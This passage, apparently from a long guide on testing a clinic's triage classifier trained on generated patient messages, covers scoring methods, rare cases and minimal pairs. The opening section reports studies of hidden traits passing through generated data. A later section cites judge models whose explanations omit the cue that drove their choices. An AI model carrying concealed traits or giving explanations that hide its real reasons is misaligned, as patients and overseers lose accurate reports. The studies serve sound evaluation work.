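*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Penalizing the student for moving away from the original model's predictions, most heavily early in training, substantially reduced transfer. The timing of the penalty mattered, which may partly explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, the clinic can't rely on regularization as a safeguard.

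For a clinic that fully fine-tunes an unrelated encoder on 8,000 messages, the risk looks low on either account. The risk is higher for a clinic that trains a LoRA adapter on the same base model as its generator, and a larger and more varied training set could raise it further. A clinic can't determine its risk by auditing the data alone, because the same messages may have no hidden effect under one training method and a strong one under another.

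### Searching for a hidden trait

The data contains some information about the trait, even if no reader can see it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to recover it by searching for the system prompt that makes the generated text most probable. They show that, in theory and under mild conditions, the best-fitting prompt is the one the generator had. In practice, they optimize a sequence of numerical vectors in place of a prompt, then ask the model to put it into words, sentence by sentence, and keep the wording that fits the data best.

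In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from generators with a favourite animal, the method produced a prompt that named the animal. It also worked on data from Llama models whose students had barely acquired the preference. It was much less reliable when the preference came from directly changing the generator's internal activations instead of from a prompt.

The search should mainly return something like the developers' prompt when it is run on the clinic's own messages. It could be more useful on a vendor's dataset, where it might reveal an instruction that the vendor did not disclose. The search requires access to a model's weights, so a clinic can't run it on a generator available only through a company's interface.

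Testing the student directly is easier, but the trait to look for may differ from the generator's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave generators a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how the students' preferences changed across 30 options. In 678 of 900 evaluations (75.3%), another option gained more than the generator's favourite. For example, a generator whose assigned favourite was emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. If the clinic knows that its generator underrates pain in women, it should also test the student for related biases, such as underrating fatigue in women or pain in older patients.

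Tests for inherited traits need a control student trained on data from a generator without the trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* found that training on such data can still shift a student's preferences, and that a preference may rise and then fall during training. A tester who measures only at the end could therefore mistake ordinary drift for an inherited trait, or miss a trait that was stronger earlier.

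The generator may have learned from another model's output. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of models, each on data from the one before. In chains where the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later students. A clinic checking whether its generator and student are related should therefore also ask which models wrote the generator's training data, though many developers don't publish this.

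## Borderline, ambiguous and rare cases

Most of a clinic's messages resemble earlier ones. A student can label them correctly by *prototype matching*, which means comparing each new message with a typical urgent message and a typical routine one, then choosing the closer match. Unlike the closing-line rule, this method can use real clinical facts, but it doesn't weigh them as an expert would. It counts the swollen calf and the recent operation as just two points of resemblance among many, along with the patient's tone and the length of the message. For a nurse, those two facts together are enough to decide, however cheerful the rest of the message is.

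Typical cases can't show whether a model weighs the facts or judges by resemblance to a prototype. A typical urgent message has a dangerous symptom, a sudden start and a frightened patient, so both methods give the same answer. If 97% of test messages are typical, a model that matches prototypes can fail on all the rest and still score 97%. Detecting this requires test messages in which the decisive fact appears without the features that usually accompany it.

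### Moving one fact in steps

A *graded series* is a set of messages in which one relevant fact changes in steps from clearly routine to clearly urgent while everything else stays the same. A pair of messages that differ in one detail can show whether a student reacts to that detail, and a series also shows where the student's answer changes.

In an invented example, the nurses write, "New knee two weeks ago. Temperature 36.8 this morning. Wound is dry and I'm eating fine." They make six more versions by raising only the temperature, 0.4 degrees at a time. They then copy all seven messages and add "I'm really frightened, please help" to each copy. Twenty nurses label every version and agree that the added sentence doesn't change their answers. The last two columns give a prototype matcher's probability that the message is urgent.

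| Temperature (°C) | Nurses who say urgent | Matcher, calm series | Matcher, frightened series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.8 | 0 of 20 | 1% | 62% |
| 37.2 | 0 of 20 | 2% | 73% |
| 37.6 | 3 of 20 | 3% | 82% |
| 38.0 | 12 of 20 | 5% | 88% |
| 38.4 | 18 of 20 | 8% | 92% |
| 38.8 | 20 of 20 | 12% | 95% |
| 39.2 | 20 of 20 | 18% | 97% |

The matcher responds to temperature in the right direction. But each step adds only 0.5 to its log-odds, while the frightened sentence adds 5, so its predicted probability never crosses 50% in either series.

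A student that follows the nurses' rule crosses 50% near 38 degrees in both series. The alarm-symptom rule gives the same result for all 14 messages because they all mention the same symptom, and the closing-line rule does too because none of them includes a question about whether to come in. Developers need the second series because, on the calm series alone, these two rules and the prototype matcher could all label all seven messages "routine".

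A student model may also have learned a mistaken threshold from its generator, for example that anything above 37.5 degrees is urgent. It would then start labeling cases urgent at too low a temperature, but that temperature would be the same in both series. Developers can check for this by having the generator label the series too.

A flat response can also result from how the model processes numbers. Small encoders split numbers into pieces and may read "38.4" badly, so some series should use words, such as "a bit warm" and "shivering under two blankets". The test also needs many series built on different facts, such as how long a wound has bled or how many hours ago the patient last urinated. Seven versions of one message are nearly identical, so the margin of error depends on the number of series, not the number of messages.

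### Scoring against a divided panel

The messages at 37.6 and 38.4 degrees are borderline. The one at 38.0, on which the nurses split 12 to 8, is ambiguous if they split the same way in a private vote after discussing it.

Instead of marking either label wrong on such a message, developers can compare the student's probability with the panel's *vote share*, the fraction of members who chose each label. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared error of a probability. If the student gives probability $p$ to "urgent", and $y_i$ is 1 when nurse $i$ votes urgent and 0 otherwise, the average over $n$ nurses is

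$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p-y_i)^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the share who voted urgent. Lower is better. The term $q(1-q)$ comes from the nurses' own disagreement, and no student can remove it.

For the 12–8 split, $q$ is 0.6. A student that answers 0.98 is almost exactly right about 12 nurses and almost completely wrong about 8:

$$0.6\times 0.02^2+0.4\times 0.98^2=0.384.$$

A student that answers 0.60 scores 0.240, the best possible. Scoring against the majority label alone reverses their order.

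| Student's probability of urgent | Brier score against all 20 votes | Brier score against the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.384 | 0.0004 |
| 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.160 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.02 | 0.576 | 0.960 |

The third row shows a weakness of the method. A student that answers 0.50 to everything does nearly as well on this message as one that answers with the vote share. Developers should therefore mix ambiguous messages with clear ones, where the penalty is 0.25 for always answering 0.50 and close to zero for a good student.

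The panel also has to be large. If 12 of 20 nurses vote urgent, the share of all such nurses who would vote urgent could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. If the true share is 0.6, a student that predicts exactly 0.6 will still have an average squared error of $0.24/n$ against the observed share from $n$ nurses, which is 0.012 with 20 nurses but 0.08 with three.

A poor score here may reflect general overconfidence rather than an artifact, because the student's training messages each had a single label, with no record of divided votes. Developers can correct general overconfidence by rescaling the student's probabilities using a separate set of messages. If the student still gives the same probability at 38.0 degrees as at 39.2 after that, it can't distinguish an ambiguous message from a clear one.

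*Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) tested four language models on 81 multiple-choice questions from the 2025 St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference. Between 61 and 69 specialists had voted on each question, an unusually large panel for this kind of comparison. The models chose the panel's most popular answer 54% to 64% of the time. They agreed with the panel less than 50% of the time where it had little consensus and 75% to 100% of the time where it was nearly unanimous.

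That pattern doesn't show that the models reason worse about hard questions. A specialist drawn at random from the panel would produce it too, because she would match the most popular answer only as often as the panel chose it. Comparing the models' probabilities with the panel's vote shares would have avoided this problem, but the study recorded only one choice per model for each question.

On 40 of the questions, at most two models picked the panel's favourite. One oncologist reviewed these and attributed 18 to missing evidence or weaker reasoning. The other 22 apparent failures were not clear mistakes in the reviewer's judgment. In 14 the models had chosen a defensible alternative, and in eight they had raised a point that the evidence supported.

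### Script concordance tests

Medical schools use *script concordance tests* to assess judgment under uncertainty. Each question describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis or treatment, and then adds one new piece of information. The examinee rates how the new information affects the proposal, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), and the score depends on how a panel of experienced clinicians answered.

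*Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing these tests, gives the usual scoring rule. The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If 15 members chose −2, two chose −1 and one chose 0, those answers earn 1, 2/15 (0.13) and 1/15 (0.07). The other two possible answers earn nothing.

A randomly chosen panel member would average about 0.85 on that question, so a model's score should be compared with physicians' scores, not with 100%. The rule also gives full credit for the most popular answer regardless of how confident the model was, so it can't replace the Brier score.

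Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, simulated guessing on three tests, and the guesser scored two standard deviations below the average examinee. They also simulated an examinee who always answers 0, which is a sensible baseline for models too.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025) assembled 750 script concordance questions from ten medical datasets and compared language models with 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The models did much worse on these questions than they usually do on medical multiple-choice tests. They matched or beat students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

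PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes the later journal version, which covered ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, ahead of GPT-4o (63.9%) and DeepSeek R1 (55.5%). Models tuned for reasoning overused the extreme answers. Models also often changed their judgment when new information should not have affected it. A model that matches cases to prototypes would do this whenever an irrelevant detail made a case look more typical, but general overconfidence could also cause it.

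*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives newer models a harder version of the test, with 194 cases built from real emergency department notes. The model receives evidence in stages, and at each stage it rates the new evidence's effect and ranks up to five competing diagnoses. Two attending physicians answered every item independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

The physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. The models' agreement with the settled answers ranged from 0.54 for Phi-4 to 0.69 for o4-mini on a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones. GPT-5.2 scored 0.68 with or without extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its rating on 737 of 787 items with extended reasoning and on 418 without it.

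*ER-Reason*'s answer key contains one settled rating per item, so it can't show whether a model was unsure about the same items as the physicians. A clinic that wants to check this would have to keep each physician's vote.

A student classifier can't answer on a five-point scale, but developers can run it on a message with and without the new sentence and measure the change in its log-odds of "urgent". If the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.70, for example, the log-odds rise by about 1.7. Developers can then check whether these changes grow with the panel's average rating. AI can write script concordance tests, and *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* evaluates some for teaching, but nurses should write the items used to test the student, because otherwise a language model would again be choosing the situations.

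### Why generators write few unusual cases

Real generators produce messages that are far more repetitive than those in the clinic's inbox, but some presentations would be rare even in a perfect imitation. If one real message in 5,000 describes a certain emergency, a perfect imitation with 10,000 messages would contain two on average.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four language models from different developers for 20,000 stories, using five versions of the request "write a story". A lighthouse appears in 51.2% of the stories, and 88.3% contain at least one of 11 words, such as "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker". "Elias" appears about 900 times as often as in a collection of contemporary novels.

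The models did not simply copy common material. Hamilton and Mimno traced the 11 words through each training stage of OLMo 3, whose training data is public. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used after pretraining contain any of them. The share rises from 3.0% in the first of these later stages, which trains on example answers, to 10.9% in the last, which uses reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training after pretraining steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters and towards a few safe stories, but haven't tested this.

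A clinic's prompt would be much more detailed than "write a story", and including a list of complaints and ages would make the messages vary in those respects. They can still be repetitive in whatever the prompt leaves open, such as how a patient with a clot describes her leg. Filtering may make this worse, because a second model that checks labels is likely to reject a calm message labeled "urgent" when the label looks like a mistake.

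Generated clinical conversations show how closely a generator can follow its instructions. In *LLM-Based Data Generation and Clinical Skills Evaluation for Low-Resource French OSCEs*, Huang, Bourgeade and Illina (2026) had GPT-4o write transcripts of a practical exam in which medical students interview an actor playing a patient. GPT-4o worked from the exam's checklist, and the simulated students failed only 10.6% of the 179 items. The failure rate rose to 39.7% when the researchers distorted some of the checklist items before generation.

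Even then, the transcripts rarely strayed beyond the listed items, whereas real students do unexpected things. Huang and colleagues call their transcripts more idealized than real exams. This is an informed judgment, because there is no public collection of real French transcripts to compare them with.

*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of variety in descriptions of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. Official criteria allow over 600,000 combinations of symptoms, but 11 models given only a patient's demographic details and type of trauma tended to write one template per type of trauma. Clinicians judged 22% of these descriptions to be human-written.

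To produce unusual combinations, a program outside the model randomly chose each patient's psychological features and the causal links between them, and the model had to write a description that contained them. Clinicians judged 85% of these descriptions to be human-written. A clinic could likewise draw the symptom, its course, the patient's history and the tone separately at random, then have nurses label the resulting cases. The combinations won't occur at realistic rates, but drawing them this way keeps the model from habitually pairing dangerous symptoms with an alarmed tone.

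The same study found that perceived quality varied between demographic groups, and that the added structure reduced the variation by a factor of 1.5 to 7. Quality ratings can't show whether the descriptions stereotype patients, so the clinic has to count how often each group appears with each condition in the real and generated messages. If women send half of the real messages about heart attacks but only a tenth of the generated ones, a student model can learn to treat a woman's chest pain as routine.

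Garcia, Chua and Brah argue in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (2025) that the same message can call for a different response when it comes from an unusual patient. "The cartel is after me" normally comes from someone in danger from criminals, and a model will respond accordingly, but a patient with untreated paranoid schizophrenia who sends it needs a different response. They present no measurements, but their argument also applies to triage labels. The test should include messages whose usual label is wrong because of a line in the patient's history.

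### Measuring what is missing

Repetition can be measured with the *effective number* of complaints. If a share $p_t$ of the messages concerns complaint $t$, then

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=2^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t.$$

Suppose chest pain makes up half of the generated urgent messages and four other complaints share the rest equally. The entropy $H$ is then 2 bits, so the effective number of complaints is $2^2 = 4$, the same as in a set with four equally common complaints. If the clinic's real urgent messages were spread evenly over 16 complaints, their effective number would be 16.

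*Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to reports that four AI systems wrote from chest scans. The effective number of two-word phrases was 2,402 in radiologists' reports and between 271 and 1,393 in the systems' reports.

They also ranked 18 kinds of finding by how common they were and compared the top and bottom quarters. The four systems reported between 18.7% and 30.0% of the most common findings that were present, but only 0% to 8.8% of the rarest. A fifth system, which detected the findings before writing the report, reported about 62% of both groups. These systems had to read scans, so some of the drop on rare findings comes from poor vision rather than repetitive writing. A clinic can make the same comparison by reporting its student's recall separately for the rarest and most common urgent complaints.

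### Where rare cases come from

Waiting for rare messages to arrive takes too long. If a presentation occurs in one message in 2,000, collecting 30 examples takes about 60,000 messages. Published case reports are a faster source because doctors write them when a patient is unusual.

*CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) turned 3,562 reports from one medical journal into a diagnostic test. The reports cover rare diseases, unusual presentations of common ones and unexpected responses to treatment. GPT-4o chose the right diagnosis from four options 87.9% of the time.

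That score probably overstates diagnostic ability. The wrong options are the diagnoses whose names a text-comparison model rated closest in meaning to the right one, and some are implausible. One question lists both Gorlin syndrome, an inherited disorder, and "Goniosynechiae, right eye" as options. GPT-4o still scored 76.8% when given only the first fifth of each report. Perets and colleagues also acknowledge that the tested models may have been trained on the reports.

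Case reports have their own selection bias. Authors choose patients who surprised them and whose diagnosis they eventually found, and editors choose among those reports. The authors also know the diagnosis when they write, so they tend to mention the details that led to it. A nurse who adapts a report should write only what the patient could have known and said at first contact.

Teaching collections, by contrast, tend to favour prototypical cases. *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) draws 5,188 questions from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks. Experts wrote and checked this material, but casebooks usually feature patients who illustrate a diagnosis well, and Oren and colleagues note the same skew in hand-made collections. A model that only matches cases to prototypes could do well on such collections. The clinic's own near misses, such as patients it first told to wait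 and later sent to hospital, are closer to what the student will face, though they over-represent the mistakes the clinic's staff happen to make.

A test rich in rare cases can't measure the student's overall accuracy, wherever the cases come from. If rare messages make up 2% of the inbox, and the student gets 60% of them and 95% of the rest right, then its overall accuracy is 94.3%. The clinic should report both the 94.3% and the 60%.

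### No errors in 30 cases

Suppose the student labels all 30 rare urgent messages correctly. If its true error rate on such messages is $p$, the chance of a perfect result is $(1-p)^{30}$. That chance falls to 5% only when $p$ reaches 9.5%, so the clinic can't rule out that the student misses nearly one such patient in ten. A shortcut called the *rule of three* gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$ on the error rate after $n$ cases without an error. The student would have to get 300 cases right to bring the limit down to 1%. One error in 30 raises the limit to about 15%.

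The rule of three applies to any check that finds no errors. Perets and colleagues used a language model to delete the final diagnosis from each case report. They inspected 35 reports and found the diagnosis still there in 5. After a second round of deletion, they inspected another 35 and found none. By the rule, up to about 9% of the 3,562 reports, or some 300, could still have named the diagnosis.

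The calculation assumes that the 30 messages are a random sample of the rare messages the student will receive. If they are all variations on the swollen calf, they provide little evidence about how the student handles any other emergency. Testing one message from each of 30 different emergencies gives a rough idea of its average performance, but shows almost nothing about how it handles any particular emergency.

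### Missing knowledge or a shortcut

A student can also fail on a rare case because its training didn't cover the condition. The remedy is then to add more cases of that kind, but if the student failed because it learned a shortcut, more messages from the same generator could strengthen the shortcut.

The nurses can first give the student a textbook description of the same condition in a neutral tone. If the student labels that correctly but misses the unusual version, it has partly learned the condition but relies too much on how it usually looks. If it misses both, it probably never learned the condition. Developers can then search the training messages for the condition, add about 20 expert-written examples with varied wording, and retrain. If the student then correctly labels new, unusual messages about the condition, a gap in coverage caused the earlier failure. A model trained on real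 cases that also lack the condition is a good control, because it should fail too.

A study reported in The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* used a similar contrast with exam questions. The researchers replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of 100 questions. A model that solves the original question but fails the altered one had enough knowledge to answer the original. It may have matched a familiar answer, or it may avoid "None of the other answers" as an option.

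Results are harder to interpret when a model is given the missing reasoning. When Mehandru and colleagues added a physician's explanation at each stage, the models' accuracy on the final diagnosis rose from 50–70% to 71–86%. They suggest that the models struggled to update their beliefs and did not merely lack knowledge. But in one sample explanation, the physician wrote that a clot in the lung doesn't classically cause abdominal tenderness and is therefore the least likely diagnosis, which gave the models a medical fact and part of the answer. And when the models saw all the evidence at once, they still chose the wrong diagnosis about 40% of the time, so they may well have lacked the knowledge.

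Better evidence comes from a model that uses a fact in one case and ignores it in another. In seven of the breast cancer questions, no model mentioned a major drug trial relevant to the answer, but one of the models applied the same trial's results correctly elsewhere. At least that model had access to the results and failed to use them in the seven questions.

Expert review can also change what counts as a failure. Perets and colleagues showed two of GPT-4o's errors to physicians, who concluded that a physician could have made the same mistakes. In one case, the model diagnosed a parasitic infection in a woman whose recorded diagnosis was suspected lupus with kidney disease. Laboratory tests had found the parasite in her urine three times, and the title of the original report includes both conditions.

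## Pairs of cases that differ in one detail

For a graded series, a nurse has to write many versions of one message. A *minimal pair* needs only two versions, which differ in one detail, so the same effort can cover many more details. In a *label-changing pair*, that detail is a fact that should change the expert label. In a *label-preserving pair*, it is something that should not affect the label, such as tone, length, sentence order or an irrelevant remark.

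The nurses can make one pair of each kind from messages they have already written:

| Message (invented) | Expert label | Alarm-symptom rule | Closing-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chest pain when I press on my ribs, same as last week when you did the ECG and it was fine. Can I get more of the gel?" | routine | urgent | routine |
| "Chest pain when I climb the stairs, same as last week when you did the ECG and it was fine. Can I get more of the gel?" | urgent | urgent | routine |
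| "Bit of a sore throat since this morning, no fever. Should I come in?" | routine | routine | urgent |
| "Bit of a sore throat since this morning, no fever. Just letting you know." | routine | routine | routine |

The stairs matter because pain on exertion can come from the heart, even after a normal ECG. A student that follows either wrong rule gives both chest pain messages the same answer, so it gets one right and one wrong. The two sore throat messages contain the same clinical facts, and only a student that follows the closing-line rule answers them differently.

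A trained classifier gives the same output every time for the same text, so if its outputs for two versions of a message differ, the edit must be the cause. With two unrelated messages, any of the differences between them could be the cause.

### Writing the pairs

The nurses and developers can work in seven steps:

1. List the facts that can change a label under the policy, using the reasons that the panel recorded with its labels.
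2. List the features that should not matter, including any cues that word counts or a discriminator found in the generated messages.
3. Draw starting messages at random, some from the nurses' opened test messages and some from the held-out generated ones.
4. For a label-changing pair, change one listed fact in as few words as possible, and keep the tone, the length and the last sentence.
5. For a label-preserving pair, change one listed feature and keep every clinical fact. Do this for both urgent and routine messages, adding the feature to some and removing it from others.
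6. Have the panel label both versions, with no nurse seeing both, and drop any pair that doesn't get the intended labels.
7. Record which detail each pair tests, and report the results for each detail.

Much of this procedure comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). A *contrast set* is a group of edited versions of one test case, most with a different label from the original. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the experts who designed a dataset write the edits without looking at any model's answers, because the test could otherwise reflect one model's weaknesses. Most of their edits took one to three minutes each, so 200 would take a nurse three to ten hours.

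Small edits to generated messages leave the generator's wording in place. Suppose a nurse takes an urgent message that ends with "Should I come in?" and changes only the fact that made it urgent. A student that learned to rely on the closing line will still answer "urgent", which is now wrong. A pair like this tests whether the student follows a cue when the facts point the other way, whereas an expert-written test measures how the student does without the generator's cues.

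### Scoring both answers together

Scoring 100 pairs as 200 separate messages would hide the failure developers are looking for. When the edit changes the correct label, a student that ignores the edited fact still gives both versions the same answer. With two possible labels, exactly one of those answers is right, so the student scores 50% on these pairs.

*Consistency* is the share of pairs in which both answers are right. For $n$ pairs, with messages $x_i$ and $x_i'$ and expert labels $y_i$ and $y_i'$, the consistency of a student $f$ is

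$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ f(x_i')=y_i'\big].$$

The student that ignores the edited fact has a consistency of 0%. A student with 90% accuracy whose errors are independent gets both answers right in $0.9\times 0.9=81\%$ of pairs.

Errors within a pair are often not independent. If a student's accuracy on the paired messages is $a$, its consistency can be anywhere from $2a-1$ to $a$, or from 80% to 90% in this example. At the lower end, every error falls in a different pair, so the student gives the same answer to both versions in those pairs despite the edit. At the upper end, the student gets both versions wrong whenever it gets one wrong, so its answer changes with the edit but in the wrong direction.

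*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows that accuracy and consistency can rank models differently. The paper tested detectors of misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, on 163 pairs of sentences built from templates. One sentence in a pair might call a woman a slur and the other say that using the slur is wrong. A classifier with six hand-picked cues, such as negation, had higher accuracy than one that used a learned word list (82.5% against 76.7%) but lower consistency (58.9% against 62.6%). Some of this reversal may come from 90 neutral sentences that count towards accuracy but belong to no pair.

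On the 72 pairs that contain a slur, their best classifier correctly labelled every sentence that condemned the slur but mislabelled 14 of the 72 that used it, giving both sentences in those 14 pairs the same label. A frontier language model got all the pairs right, so these pairs can test simple classifiers but not the strongest models.

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use pairs of diagnostic cases that a language model wrote. They also count how often a model that diagnosed the original case correctly repeats that diagnosis on the edited one, which separates missing the edit from not knowing the condition at all.

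### The measured drops on contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten existing datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Many were small fine-tuned encoders, like the clinic's student. Scores fell on all ten datasets, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. These are five of the results:

| Task | Original test | Edited cases | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
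| Arguments for or against a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Statements about two photos (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions that need arithmetic or sorting (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

The consistency figures aren't comparable between tasks, because a model has to get every version in a set right and the sets differ in size. BoolQ has nearly five edited versions of each original, while each film review has one. The model's accuracies on the original and edited film reviews imply a consistency of at least about 78%, and its actual consistency was almost exactly that. When it failed a pair, it nearly always gave both reviews the same label.

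The edited cases might have been harder than the originals. To check this, members of the team who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original cases and their edited versions for each of four tasks. Their accuracy on film reviews barely changed, from 94.3% to 93.9%. On Quoref, a reading comprehension task, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so harder questions may explain almost half of the model's drop on that task.

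Recording what each edit changed also made it possible to compare scores by type of edit. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 when an edit added a step of reasoning but only 47.3 when it changed the order of events. With a similar breakdown, a clinic could find that its student model responds to a change of symptom but not to a change in how long the symptom has lasted.

### Why steady answers are not enough

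Many published tests use only label-preserving edits and count how often the answer changes. A student that labels every message "routine" passes all of these tests because its answer never changes. The table compares this student with two other hypothetical students on a test where half of the label-preserving pairs are urgent.

| Student | Consistency on label-changing pairs | Same answer on label-preserving pairs | Consistency on label-preserving pairs |
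|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "routine" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Right on every original, but reverses its answer after any edit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% accuracy with independent errors | 81% | 82% | 81% |

Label-changing pairs aren't enough on their own either. A student that changes its answer after every edit is perfectly consistent on these pairs, which looks like expert judgment, but it also changes its answer when only the tone of a message changes and the correct label stays the same.

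Research on image recognition had this problem when it concentrated on making classifiers ignore small changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, pointed out that networks can also be too insensitive to changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, then tested a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change below a set size could alter its correct answer. They edited images by hand within that limit, and people saw a different digit in 88% of the results. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the edited images, because the guarantee made it ignore changes that turned one digit into another.

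Language models can also give the same answer when a changed detail calls for a different one. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models 50 programming problems and ran their code on each problem's original tests. The code still passed in 85% of cases after they deleted most of a problem's text. They also reversed decisive words, such as "max" to "min", which should make a correct program fail the original tests, but 46% of the programs still passed. That figure fell to 34% when they replaced the function's descriptive name with a neutral one, so the models had relied partly on the name. The programs that failed the original tests did not necessarily solve the new problem, since 8% to 15% of problems went unsolved even before any edit.

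### Irrelevant remarks in medical cases

In the message about the swollen calf, the patient guesses that he "probably slept on it wrong". An experienced nurse wouldn't let that guess lower the urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of similar remarks on OpenAI's health service. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the service received each in 16 versions that differed in the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms.

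In half of the cases, the physicians considered either of two levels of urgency reasonable. In these cases, remarks that played down the symptoms raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 32 recommendations that shifted after such remarks, 30 were still clinically acceptable. The remarks had no significant effect in the clear cases. A clinic that builds its pairs only from typical messages could therefore miss a sensitivity that appears in cases near the line between two labels.

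Race and sex had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out an effect. The results were compatible with the service underrating urgency anywhere from 8 percentage points less often to 14 points more often for Black patients than for white patients.

Adding information that looks reassuring can change the service's response more than adding a remark. In one case, a patient described suicidal thoughts, and the service showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions. When the clinicians added normal laboratory results, which don't make such thoughts less dangerous, the banner appeared in none.

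Asking a model to explain its answer is no substitute for editing the case. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o was asked to choose the better of two answers to a question, each labelled with an invented date. It chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was dated 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. None of its explanations mentioned the dates. In a larger version with six models, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), two models mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations on factual questions, but their choices still shifted by 32 and 37 percentage points.

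Both studies calculate the shift as a difference between two averages, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a frightened tone changes ten answers from routine to urgent and ten from urgent to routine, the share of urgent answers stays the same, so developers should count changed answers pair by pair.

### Preference models that favour length, lists and jargon

A *preference model* predicts which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Developers use such models to train and compare chatbots, so a preference model that has learned a shortcut can pass it on to the chatbots. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used altered pairs to measure how preference models respond to length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness.

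For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to contain more of the feature, then rewrote that version to take the feature out again. Each pair consists of the two rewritten versions, rather than one rewrite and the original, so that both carry any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair. The *skew* is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and the *miscalibration* is the share in which its choice differs from the human majority.

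Four models trained to score answers chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. People mostly chose the lists too, so the models' preference for lists is a smaller fault than the 89.5% suggests. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than choosing at random. A test that counted any effect of formatting as an error would have wrongly ranked the preference for lists as the more serious problem. The panel should therefore also label the pairs whose two versions are supposed to get the same label.

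The models' training data contained weaker versions of some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, yet the models favoured jargon far more than people did. Training may therefore turn a slight cue into a strong preference, though the imbalance in the data may not be the only cause. Zhang and Pavlick, however, saw no consistent effect from a small increase in the word-overlap cue, so developers can't predict a student's behaviour from the size of a cue alone.

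### Training on altered pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to repair the models with more altered text. They took training comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the answer that people had rejected, and trained the models to keep preferring the other answer. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark for preference models hardly changed. The results differed widely between features:

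| Feature | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

With 100 pairs per feature, changes of three to five points may be noise. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the models favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, and the training pushed both preferences down. Every new example put the feature in the losing answer, so a model could learn that the feature itself was bad.

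A clinic could make the same mistake. If its student treats a frightened tone as a sign of urgency, adding only frightened routine messages may teach it that frightened patients can wait. Developers should instead add calm and frightened versions of each message, both urgent and routine, and give the two versions the same label. They also need new pairs for testing, preferably written by nurses who did not write the training pairs. GPT-4o produced both the training and test edits in the preference study, so some of the improvement may apply only to its style of rewriting.

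### Harmless and damaging edits to research papers

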